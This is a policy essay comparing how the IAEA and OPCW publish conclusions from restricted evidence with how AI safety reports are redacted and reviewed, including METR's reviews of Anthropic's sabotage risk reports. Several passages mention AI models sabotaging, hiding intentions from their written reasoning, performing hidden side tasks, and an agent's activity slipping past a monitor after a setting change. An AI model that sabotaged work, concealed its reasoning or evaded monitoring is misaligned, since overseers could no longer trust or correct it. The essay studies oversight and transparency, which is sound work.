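### How a year's evidence becomes a public statement

At each step from the inspection to the public statement, more people can read the result and it contains less detail.

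| Step | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection data | Measurements, images, seal checks and sample results | Agency staff who need it; the inspected country receives its own results |
| Evaluation of each country | Whether everything the agency knows about the country fits together | Agency staff |
| Safeguards Implementation Report | Conclusions for all countries, problems in particular ones, and details of the agency's work | Member governments |
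| Safeguards Statement and Background | Conclusions for groups of countries, with explanations | Everyone |

Analysts evaluate a country by comparing its declarations with inspection results, satellite images and public information. They look for inconsistencies, such as imports of equipment that no declared plant would need, which can raise questions even if the country has passed every inspection.

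The Director General then sends the Safeguards Implementation Report to the Board, which discussed the report for 2025 in June 2026. Australia asked for the public release of the Safeguards Statement and its Background, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN, Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The rest of the report is officially restricted, but a copy of the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) is available on a law blog. Its contents list begins with the same Statement and Background that the agency publishes.

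This is a good design for a restricted report. The public part is also the report's opening, so every government that reads the full text can see whether the public conclusions match the evidence. If the agency wrote a separate public version, the two could differ without anyone outside the agency noticing.

### The broader conclusion and the other groups

The agency writes its conclusions in fixed phrases. It states what it found "no indication" of, and then what it concludes from that. An Arabic news report on the latest statement, El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, gives the number of countries in each group for 2025:

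| Group | Countries | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
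| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated protocol for small quantities | 11 | None |
| Older agreements covering particular items (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Nuclear-weapon states in the NPT | 5 | Safeguarded material at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
| Other NPT members with no comprehensive agreement in force | 3 | None |

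The conclusion for the 75 countries is called the broader conclusion. It differs from the next one by a single word, "all" instead of "declared", but requires much more evidence. The agency must have found no sign that the country diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The conclusion still rests on what inspectors found, so it can't rule out a secret programme that left no trace.

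A country with the broader conclusion can move to integrated safeguards, which Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) describes as the most effective and efficient combination of the available measures. Of the 75 countries with the broader conclusion for 2024, 71 were under integrated safeguards, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA). Governments also publicize the conclusion. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) reports on the United Arab Emirates' announcement that it had received the broader conclusion for the fourth year.

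### What the groups hide

The agency applied safeguards in 190 countries in 2025, but the table's first six groups add up to only 189. The missing country is almost certainly Iran, which has a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol in force, and which the agency discussed separately. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the agency could not draw any conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities.

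Even so, Iran seems to count as a success in the headline figure. The agency reported drawing conclusions for 179 countries, but the groups of countries with a conclusion add up to 178. The extra country appears to be Iran, for which the agency presumably reached a conclusion about some material but not about the stockpile that most worries other governments.

The group of 63 is just as mixed. A country may be in it because its additional protocol is new and the agency needs a few years to finish the evaluation, or because inspectors have unanswered questions. According to the European Union, Ukraine did not receive the broader conclusion for 2025 because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from verifying some of its declared material. The agency still concluded that Ukraine's declared material remained in peaceful activities, and found no sign of a proliferation concern. Readers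 who saw only the total could not tell Ukraine from a country that was stalling.

Changes over time can mislead as well. Nuclear Engineering International reported conclusions for 189 countries in 2023. A year later, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* put the number at 175. The number fell because the agency had stopped drawing conclusions for 15 countries with outdated small quantities protocols, which are exemptions for countries with little or no nuclear material, and not because of a wave of cheating. The IAEA explained that it couldn't draw a credible conclusion under the old text, which suspends some of the agency's rights and these countries' duty to submit an initial report on their material.

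The agency was right to tighten its standard, and it explained the change. The number of countries without a conclusion fell to 11 in 2025, after Grenada, Kyrgyzstan, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia updated their protocols. But "no conclusion" now covers both small countries with old paperwork and Iran, which has hundreds of kilograms of uranium that inspectors can't find. An AI assessor that used "no conclusion" would have to give the reason each time, or readers might treat a missing document as a sign of danger.

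### How reports on Iran reach the public

The public Background names countries with serious problems. *IAEA's report for 2024 on safeguards* (2025), on the blog Soldier of the Pen, shows that the edition for 2024 discussed Iran's outstanding issues at length. The agency's group conclusions are therefore only partly anonymous, and a country loses much of that anonymity when it stops cooperating.

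The Director General also writes separate reports to the Board on individual countries. In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment of possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran. The IAEA's resulting report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), found that Iran had not credibly explained nuclear traces at three undeclared places, which the agency linked to a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

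These reports are confidential at first. The Board can release them later, as the cover of a report on Iran by the IAEA (2025) shows it did at its meeting on 20 November 2025. Journalists usually see them sooner. On 4 June 2026, the news agency AFP quoted a confidential report that called the lack of access in Iran a "proliferation concern", although the Board was not due to discuss the report until the following week. Space War carried the AFP story as *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*, and ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) covered a confidential report on the same day.

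On 10 June the IAEA Board demanded that Iran give inspectors access and account for its near-weapons-grade uranium, but it did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (2026). In their joint statement *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026), France, Germany, the UK and the US complained that 440 kg of highly enriched uranium had been unaccounted for since the previous June. They acknowledged that inspectors faced safety problems, but argued that Iran could arrange visits when it wanted to.

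Iran published a reply in ILNA's *یادداشت توضیحی در مورد گزارش مدیرکل آژانس به شورای حکام* (2026). It maintained that it was meeting its obligations and blamed the disruption on American and Israeli attacks, which the Director General had not condemned. It also pointed out that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime, and accused the agency of reopening settled technical issues under political pressure.

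The two sides were arguing in public about a report that most people had seen only in fragments. Leaks inform the public sooner, but whoever leaks a report can choose which passages people see. Iran has long complained that leaks breach the IAEA's duty of confidentiality. Once newspapers have published extracts, releasing the whole text quickly is fairer to everyone, including the country it criticises.

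### What the OPCW may keep secret

Chemical inspectors visit ordinary factories as well as military sites, so they see a lot of valuable information that has nothing to do with weapons. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, requires them to request only the information they need and not to record anything irrelevant that they happen to see. Plans and photographs can stay locked up at the factory. Even in its own files, the OPCW must, as far as possible, store information in a form that doesn't directly identify the site.

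The precautions extend to inspectors' clothes and equipment. A sleeve or a filter can pick up traces of a company's chemicals, which a laboratory could analyse. OPCW (2017) therefore provides for cleaning equipment, changing clothes and, as a last resort, leaving equipment behind.

The OPCW has three levels of classification:

| Level | Harm from unauthorised disclosure | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
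| OPCW Restricted | Would be prejudicial | General reports on the results of inspections |
| OPCW Protected | May cause substantial damage | Inspection reports and unpublished information about production |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage | Samples, laboratory results, diagrams and lists of customers |

A document's classification level determines how carefully people must handle it, but not who may read it. Member states are entitled to the information they need to be sure that the others are complying, whatever its level. This includes one another's declarations and general reports on inspection results.

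The country that supplies information chooses its classification, and the OPCW can't lower the level without that country's written consent. If the country sets no time limit, the classification lasts indefinitely. But the policy forbids a country from using confidentiality to hide a violation. The country also can't keep information out of the preliminary findings if the inspectors still consider it relevant to compliance after full consultation. An AI assessor could adopt the same rules, letting a developer decide how carefully the assessor must store a document but not whether a relevant fact appears in the findings.

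Every year the OPCW reports on its inspections in two versions, a classified one for member states and a public summary. The summary for 2018, from OPCW (2019), contains no classified information but lists the laboratories that the OPCW trusts to analyse samples. The OPCW considers the summary especially valuable to member states without representatives in The Hague, where it is based, presumably because they have nobody there to read the classified version.

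### The Salisbury report

On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. A police officer, Nick Bailey, also became seriously ill. The British government identified the chemical as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, and accused Russia. It then asked the OPCW to check the identification.

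The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) is less than two pages long, but much of it describes how the team avoided depending on British evidence. The team checked the three patients' identities against official photographs, took its own blood samples and collected environmental samples around Salisbury. It tracked these samples from collection to the laboratory. It also received portions of samples the British had taken, so the laboratories could check the British analysis.

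The UK government told the OPCW's Executive Council that two laboratories analysed the environmental samples and two others analysed the blood. All four found the nerve agent. The laboratories the OPCW uses must take part in its regular tests to keep their status, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025).

The public summary confirmed the British identification without giving the chemical's name or structure, which the OPCW gave only in a classified report to member states. The UK had already publicly called the chemical a Novichok, so readers could infer its family from the two statements, but not the exact compound, the detail most useful to anyone who wanted to make it. Some of the withheld information became public in 2019, when member states added Novichok agents to the treaty's public list of controlled chemicals.

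The OPCW also said that the chemical was very pure. The UK argued that this pointed to a highly sophisticated laboratory. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre agreed that the purity supported the idea that a state had made the chemical, but added that the lack of impurities made it harder to trace. The OPCW did not say who was responsible, and its public findings do not prove that Russia was.

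Later that year a second poisoning, in nearby Amesbury, killed Dawn Sturgess and injured her partner, Charlie Rowley. OPCW (2018) found the same chemical and again gave its name and structure only in the classified report. Readers could link the two cases without knowing the chemical's identity. The OPCW could not tell whether the samples came from the same batch, because it didn't know how the bottle in Rowley's house had been stored, and weather had affected the earlier samples.

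A statement defending Russia, circulated by the United Nations (2018), objected that the UK had forbidden the OPCW even to name the chemical in public. The complaint is partly fair, because the OPCW needs a country's consent to publish information about that country. But the foreign secretary stated in the UK government's *Salisbury incident* that the UK had asked the OPCW to send the full report to every member state, including Russia. Russia could therefore read the name and have its own chemists examine the findings.

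The argument continued when Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating agent associated with Western armies. The OPCW replied that a chemical used to make BZ had been in a control sample, which its own laboratory had prepared to check the other laboratories' work, and that this had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. The explanation is convincing, but the public couldn't check it against the laboratory's report. A government that reads a restricted text can quote it misleadingly, so the assessor needs permission to publish enough to correct the record.

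### The dispute over Douma

The OPCW had much more trouble defending its findings on Douma, a Syrian town near Damascus where more than 40 people died in an attack on 7 April 2018, when rebels held the town. In March 2019, an OPCW fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine. The mission was not allowed to say who had done it. Much of the later argument concerned two yellow gas cylinders. If they had fallen from the sky, they must have come from an aircraft, and the rebels had none.

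In May 2019 an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, leaked. It concluded that the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand. WikiLeaks later published emails and drafts in which another inspector objected to changes to the mission's interim report. The dissenters argued that the chemical traces were too weak to establish the use of chlorine and that the victims' symptoms didn't fit. Syria and Russia used the leaks to argue that rebels had staged the attack.

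The OPCW investigated how the documents had leaked. In February 2020 its Director-General, Fernando Arias, announced that the two inspectors had deliberately breached confidentiality. He said their information was incomplete because the mission did most of its analysis after they were no longer involved. Henderson had helped the mission but was not a member of it, and the other inspector had never gone to Douma. Their supporters, including the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, replied that the organisation was discrediting its critics instead of letting them present their scientific case.

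In January 2023, a separate OPCW team with the power to identify attackers reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people. The team had examined the rival theory that the attack was staged and had commissioned new technical analysis. Syria and Russia rejected the report. Its findings make the staging theory hard to sustain, but they came almost five years after the attack.

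Confidentiality probably prolonged the dispute. The OPCW's policy states that a draft report may be more sensitive than the final version, and it requires the Director-General to investigate suspected leaks. These rules protect countries and companies, but they kept a scientific disagreement inside the organisation until somebody leaked it. The US biosecurity board set a better precedent with the bird-flu papers, because its report gave the minority's reasons as well as the majority's. An assessor can usually publish a dissenting opinion in the same form as the main conclusion without revealing more evidence.

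### Trust without the data, and what an AI panel would lack

The IAEA and the OPCW ask readers to accept conclusions they can't check. Readers have some reason to accept them, because both organisations have support that the UN's scientific panel on AI mostly lacks as of late 2026.

| Support | IAEA | OPCW | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal access | Safeguards agreements | Inspections under the Convention | None to developers' files |
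| Governments that read the restricted text | Yes | Yes | No such text |
| Independent laboratories | A network that analyses samples | Designated laboratories that take regular tests | No equivalent |
| Standard phrases | Well established | Used in some reports | Could adopt them |

The most serious gap for the UN's AI panel is its lack of legal access. When the IAEA reports "no indication" of diversion, readers know that it had a right to look. If a developer refused to show the panel its incident logs, the panel could truthfully use the same words after seeing almost nothing. If a country refuses access, the IAEA's Board can report it to the Security Council. That threat hasn't restored access in Iran, but it has made the refusal a formal international dispute. The panel could do little more than mention that a company had declined.

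Restricted reports reassure outsiders mainly because governments with opposing interests read them. If the OPCW had misreported the laboratory results from Salisbury, Russia would have had a strong reason to prove it. An AI panel could create a restricted annex, but developers would probably object to giving it to every UN member, including countries with competing AI companies. An annex shared only with friendly governments would be safer but less convincing.

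The risk of a leak also grows with the number of governments that receive a report. If each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 30% with 35 governments and about 86% with 193. An annex for all UN members should therefore leave out anything that would be disastrous if published, such as working jailbreaks and pathogen recipes.

Independent laboratories would be easier to arrange. The AI panel could ask several government institutes to test the same model separately and compare their results. To check the institutes, it could copy the OPCW's practice of testing its laboratories, for example by giving each institute a model with a few planted weaknesses and seeing which weaknesses it finds. A model is harder to share than a chemical sample, though, because four laboratories can each receive a small part of a sample, while a copy of a model's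 weights gives each laboratory the developer's entire product. Testing through the developer's servers avoids this, but the laboratories then need proof that they all tested the same version.

The panel could introduce standard phrases in its next report with almost no effort. They become informative when readers know the usual wording and can see a change. For years the IAEA concluded that Iran's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. In June 2025, the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency could not provide assurance that Iran's programme was "exclusively peaceful" without Iran's help. For 2025, the agency then withheld its usual conclusion for part of Iran's declared material, a change governments could recognise without seeing any measurements.

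Such wording can still mislead people who don't know what the phrases are meant to convey. Grossi later had to explain that his warning did not mean inspectors had found Iran building a bomb, according to Fakti.bg's *No nuclear weapons found in Iran*. The AI panel could avoid some of this confusion by publishing definitions of its phrases before using them. It might write "we examined all the records we requested" for one developer and "we examined the records the company offered" for another. Readers could then tell how much access the panel had, even if it could publish none of the records.

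## Redacted and restricted versions of AI safety reports

Member governments can check the public conclusions of the IAEA and the OPCW against fuller restricted reports. AI developers' safety reports rarely have readers who can make that comparison. The nearest equivalent is an outside reviewer who reads the full text and tells the public whether the redactions matter.

### How METR checked Anthropic's redactions

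Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. By sabotage they meant harmful actions that a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

Anthropic had given a small team at METR both the full text and the version it planned to publish, and had asked for public comments on the redactions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team considered four questions:

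- Scope: what kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Justification: do the reviewers accept the reasons Anthropic gave in public?
- Balance: do the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency?
- Materiality: do the redactions bear on any of the reviewers' disagreements with the report?

Anthropic removed fairly little, mainly technical details about how it trains its models, how it filters their training data, and how model generations differ. It marked each gap where it occurred. METR confirmed this, which readers could not have done themselves. It also agreed that the missing details were either commercially sensitive or open to misuse, and that publishing them would have done little for transparency or safety.

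Only the redactions about differences between models were material to METR's assessment. Part of Anthropic's argument was that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The evidence included an estimate of the increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. METR recommended summarising this evidence. Anthropic then added to the public version that it had shared the estimate with METR, but still withheld the figure. Readers therefore know which step they have to take on trust, but they are ultimately trusting Anthropic, because METR couldn't directly verify the estimate either.

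METR's access also led to a correction. Anthropic first told the reviewers that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave its real intentions out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic check METR's review before publication, and Anthropic changed nothing. The two organisations had only an informal understanding that Anthropic was checking for confidential information, not approving the conclusions. An evaluator working with a less cooperative developer would need that limit in writing.

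### Omissions that leave no mark

METR asked the same four questions about Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), that report had five redactions, each with an explanatory footnote. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found all five reasonable, but would have added "operational security" to the public-safety label. It also thought Anthropic could publish some information from one of the redacted passages with little downside.

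These redactions had little influence on METR's conclusions. But Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and some of the answers led METR to drop or soften its objections. In one case, Anthropic disclosed that its tests of the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that the published results probably overstated this ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed errors. METR included this in its review, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave such information out of the report.

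A third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), covered Anthropic's claims about the risks of automating research. That section contained no redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had written that none of them believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR reported that one of the 16 never directly answered the question, considered Anthropic's sentence inaccurate, and expected the company to correct it. Readers could not have found this problem by counting redactions to judge the section's openness.

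For each of its 2026 reviews, METR published one version about Anthropic's original text and another that took account of expected corrections. Readers can compare the two to see which objections Anthropic resolved, but they can't do this with the 2025 review, whose earlier draft listed 23 issues while the published version lists 12.

The agreement for the May review allowed Anthropic to veto publication altogether, although METR could tell the public that a review was under way. Anthropic did not use the veto. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer to redactions.

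METR obtained better terms in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it nonpublic information for its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) had announced plans to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into public assessments of the industry. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), METR did not need the companies' approval for the final text. The *Frontier Risk Report* notes that some supporting context is missing, but it does not mark each omission. The companies' answers gave the public new information about their models' capabilities, internal use and monitoring.

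Assessors may have good reason not to mark each redaction in a report on four companies, because a black bar after a sentence about "one developer" might help readers work out which developer had something to hide. They can instead give totals at the end, for example: "We removed 14 passages, nine to protect trade secrets and five to protect security, and our conclusions do not depend on them." Readers would then know how much was missing without learning whose information it was.

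In the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR and Redwood could tell readers how significant the redactions were, but could not stop OpenAI from removing a finding just because it was nonpublic.

### Four levels of disclosure

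Charnock and colleagues study how evaluators who work inside AI companies could publish their findings. They distinguish four levels of disclosure and assume the developer receives the full findings at each level.

| Level | What the public learns | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that an assessment took place | Developers may be more willing to take part | No public pressure to fix problems |
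| Statement | The developer, purpose and dates | Assessments don't happen entirely in secret | Readers may mistake participation for a good result |
| Summary report | Scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Less text to check for secrets | Readers can't examine the evidence |
| Detailed report | Methods, specific findings, evidence and open questions as well | Outsiders can challenge the reasoning | More work, and more risk of revealing secrets |

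They recommend detailed reports at least once a quarter. The developer would publish a reply stating which recommendations it accepts, how it plans to carry them out, and why it rejects any important ones. It would then report on its progress.

A detailed report can describe specific weaknesses, so other developers can check their own systems for similar flaws. For example, METR has disclosed that changing a single setting in Anthropic's systems caused software to misclassify the activity of internal agents, making monitoring much less likely. Other developers would learn little from a summary that mentioned only gaps in monitoring.

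Some agreements might include an exit clause that lets a developer block the findings after seeing them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such a clause could encourage participation, but it would also distort the public record, much as Helaba's withdrawal made the German stress-test results look better. If three of ten assessments found serious weaknesses and the developers blocked two of those three, the apparent rate of serious weaknesses would be 12.5% instead of 30%.

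### What a narrow right to redact would allow

Charnock and colleagues accept that developers have good reason to want some control over a detailed report, but want the right to redact to be narrow. They cite a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which would let a developer remove information that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. The developer would have a limited time to request redactions and point out factual errors, and the evaluator would keep editorial control.

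The ban on removing unfavourable findings is essential because developers could otherwise call almost any bad news "commercially sensitive". Suppose a developer has publicly praised a monitoring system, and an evaluator discovers that the system missed an agent's unauthorised activity. The evaluator should publish the failure even though customers might leave as a result. The developer could reasonably ask to remove the technical details of how the agent avoided detection, at least until it had fixed the flaw.

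Near misses are harder to settle because a developer might argue that an incident doesn't belong in a summary if it did no harm, even if it exposed an important weakness. Redaction rules wouldn't help if the evaluator gave in and left the incident out of the draft. So the agreement has to protect decisions about what to include as well as what to remove.

Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to publish a materiality statement, saying whether the redactions affect the report's conclusions. It would be more useful for evaluators to be specific, for example by saying that the conclusion about monitoring depends on a redacted test, or that a redacted incident is the main reason they consider the risk higher than the developer does. Saying only that "some redactions are material" would worry readers without telling them what to doubt.

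The evaluator should judge all the redactions together. Suppose three tests support a conclusion and any one of them would be enough to establish it. The evaluator could truthfully call each redaction immaterial, because the other two tests would still support the conclusion. But if the developer removes all three, readers have no evidence left. Whether a redaction is material also depends on what the reader wants to know. A detail that doesn't change the evaluator's view of catastrophic risk could still matter to a customer who wants to know how often a model makes ordinary mistakes.

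### Objections from developers and evaluators

Developers worry that an evaluator on site will learn more than it needs to. Charnock and colleagues mention overheard conversations and employees who confide concerns they have not raised with their managers. The evaluator will still know these things even if the report is redacted. The developer can limit the damage by restricting access to unrelated work, controlling which notes leave the building, and requiring a waiting period before the evaluator joins a competitor.

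Evidence that a developer shares in confidence may also come out later in court. A federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by refusing them. Evaluators can promise to warn the developer of any legal demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. Charnock and colleagues concede that developers will have to accept much of the remaining risk, since an assessment that could never expose wrongdoing would offer little assurance.

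Evaluators mostly object to developers controlling their conclusions, not to redaction itself. METR considered Anthropic's publication check reasonable given how sensitive the shared information was. But evaluators may soften a report if they fear a lawsuit or hope for more work from the developer. Charnock and colleagues want evaluation contracts to protect good-faith testing from legal action and to rule out payments that depend on the result.

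Readers often don't know what the contract between a developer and an evaluator allows. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually negotiate access separately with each evaluator, rarely publish the terms, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments. Two reports with the same number of redactions could therefore come from very different agreements. An evaluator should at least state who could redact the report, on what grounds, and whether anyone could have stopped its publication.

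### Which details are sensitive

There is no standard procedure for reporting on the models that companies use internally. In their earlier paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers often need to hide precise details but can disclose the general facts. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug a training run. Anthropic has said that its staff widely used Mythos late in its development and reported an average fourfold gain in productivity. Readers can learn from these statements that the models contribute to research, but competitors can't use them to reconstruct either company's workflow.

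Charnock and colleagues suggest a short delay before the public learns how an internal model is related to public ones. They think developers could publish benchmark scores for internal models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

Before an assessment starts, an assessor and a developer could use these distinctions to agree on what to publish. For example, they could publish the kinds of tasks an internal model does and the share of its work that people review, but withhold the model's exact place in the training process.

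### Redaction rules in California, the EU and Illinois

Laws on AI safety reports mostly let the developer decide what to redact. They differ more in who else can see the full text.

| | California | EU code of practice | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main public document | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | Summary and redacted copy of an annual audit |
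| Grounds for removing information | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Commercial sensitivity, effectiveness of safeguards | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public and national security |
| Outside reader of the full text | None required | The EU's AI Office | The auditor |

Section 22757.12 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires any redaction to be necessary on one of the permitted grounds. The developer must describe the redaction's character and justification in the published document, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

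This is a lighter check than the one on European medicines, where the regulator rules on each commercial redaction. The section doesn't require anyone outside the company to compare the two versions. The rule also covers only redactions, while the law requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. A developer that leaves an awkward result out of a summary hasn't necessarily redacted anything, so it may not have to explain the omission. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a serious enough omission could violate that ban.

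Earlier drafts of California's law would have required more disclosure. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, lawmakers removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries sent to the state confidential. A California Assembly committee analysis describes a version that would have required annual outside audits from 2030. The final law does not require these audits. New York's law doesn't either, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

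A developer that signs the EU's code of practice sends its full model report to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI for the European Commission. The developer publishes a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out commercially sensitive information and details whose publication would weaken its safeguards. The AI Office can compare the two texts, so it could help other readers considerably by stating publicly whether the summary represents the full report fairly.

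Illinois's SB 315 will instead require large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, according to Wilson Sonsini, although the developer can impose confidentiality measures. This gives the auditor a chance to notice an unjustified redaction in the framework.

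But the developer also redacts the audit report. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the lead auditor signs the report and the developer has 30 days after receiving it to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor therefore vouches for a text that the public may see only in part. An auditor could fix this by adding a signed note after the redactions that states whether the public copy still supports the conclusions.

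State officials may not see the full report either. According to DLA Piper (2026) and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the developer sends officials the redacted version. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says officials receive a copy on request but doesn't specify which version.

Illinois developers must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. A developer that publishes documents about a model in January 2028 and withdraws the model in January 2031 would have to keep the Illinois audit until January 2036. If California's five years run from publication, the developer could delete the text it redacted from its California documents in January 2033. The Illinois rule would be better for investigators looking into a harm that took years to emerge.

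### A restricted annex for an international panel

An international panel on AI could publish its conclusions and put the confidential evidence in a restricted annex. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar split for private audits, with redacted versions for the public and full reports for company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. A panel that answers to many governments has no single regulator to receive the full report, so it would have to choose the annex's readers itself.

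A small group of technical readers would probably be the best audience for the restricted version. Governments with competing interests could each nominate some of them, so that no single country or alliance could hide a weak conclusion. If each reader had a 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten readers and 86% with 193 governments as readers.

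The readers could consult the annex in a secure room instead of receiving copies. Charnock and colleagues point to American patent cases, in which experts examine a company's source code on secured computers and may not take copies away, and each inspection is logged. The panel could keep a separate file for each developer and bar readers from working for any AI developer for a set period afterwards. A government laboratory could hold any working attack methods and pathogen instructions, and confirm to the readers what it had tested.

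These readers, and not the authors or the developers, should certify that the public report matches the annex. METR's 2025 review is a good model because the reviewers had the full and redacted versions side by side. The certificate would have to answer four questions:

- Has the panel disclosed every removal, either where it occurs or in a total?
- Does each removal fall within the grounds agreed in advance?
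- Would someone who read the annex reach the same conclusions as someone who read only the public report?
- Did developers give the panel any important evidence that appears in neither text?

METR's experience with Anthropic's private answers shows why the last question is necessary. The panel should publish any disagreement among the readers, as the US biosecurity board did with the bird-flu papers. It should also include a digital fingerprint of the annex in the published report, so that later readers can tell whether the annex has been altered.

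The panel also needs to decide when to open the annex. Different kinds of evidence stop being sensitive at different times:

| Evidence | When to open it |
|---|---|
| Results on an unreleased model | When the developer releases or abandons the model |
| A weakness in safeguards | After the developer fixes it and the panel checks for close variants |
| Training methods and use of computing power | After two years, unless the developer justifies an extension |
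| Statements by employees | Only with the employee's consent |

A serious incident should trigger an early review of the relevant file, because evidence that seemed unimportant when the panel wrote its report may help explain what went wrong. The same should happen if someone misquotes the annex in public.

The certifying readers should decide on extensions, because a developer that could extend its own protection would have little reason to let it end. Developers may still share less if they know the annex will eventually be opened. The panel should therefore agree on the dates before it asks for files, and name in the public report any developers that refused.
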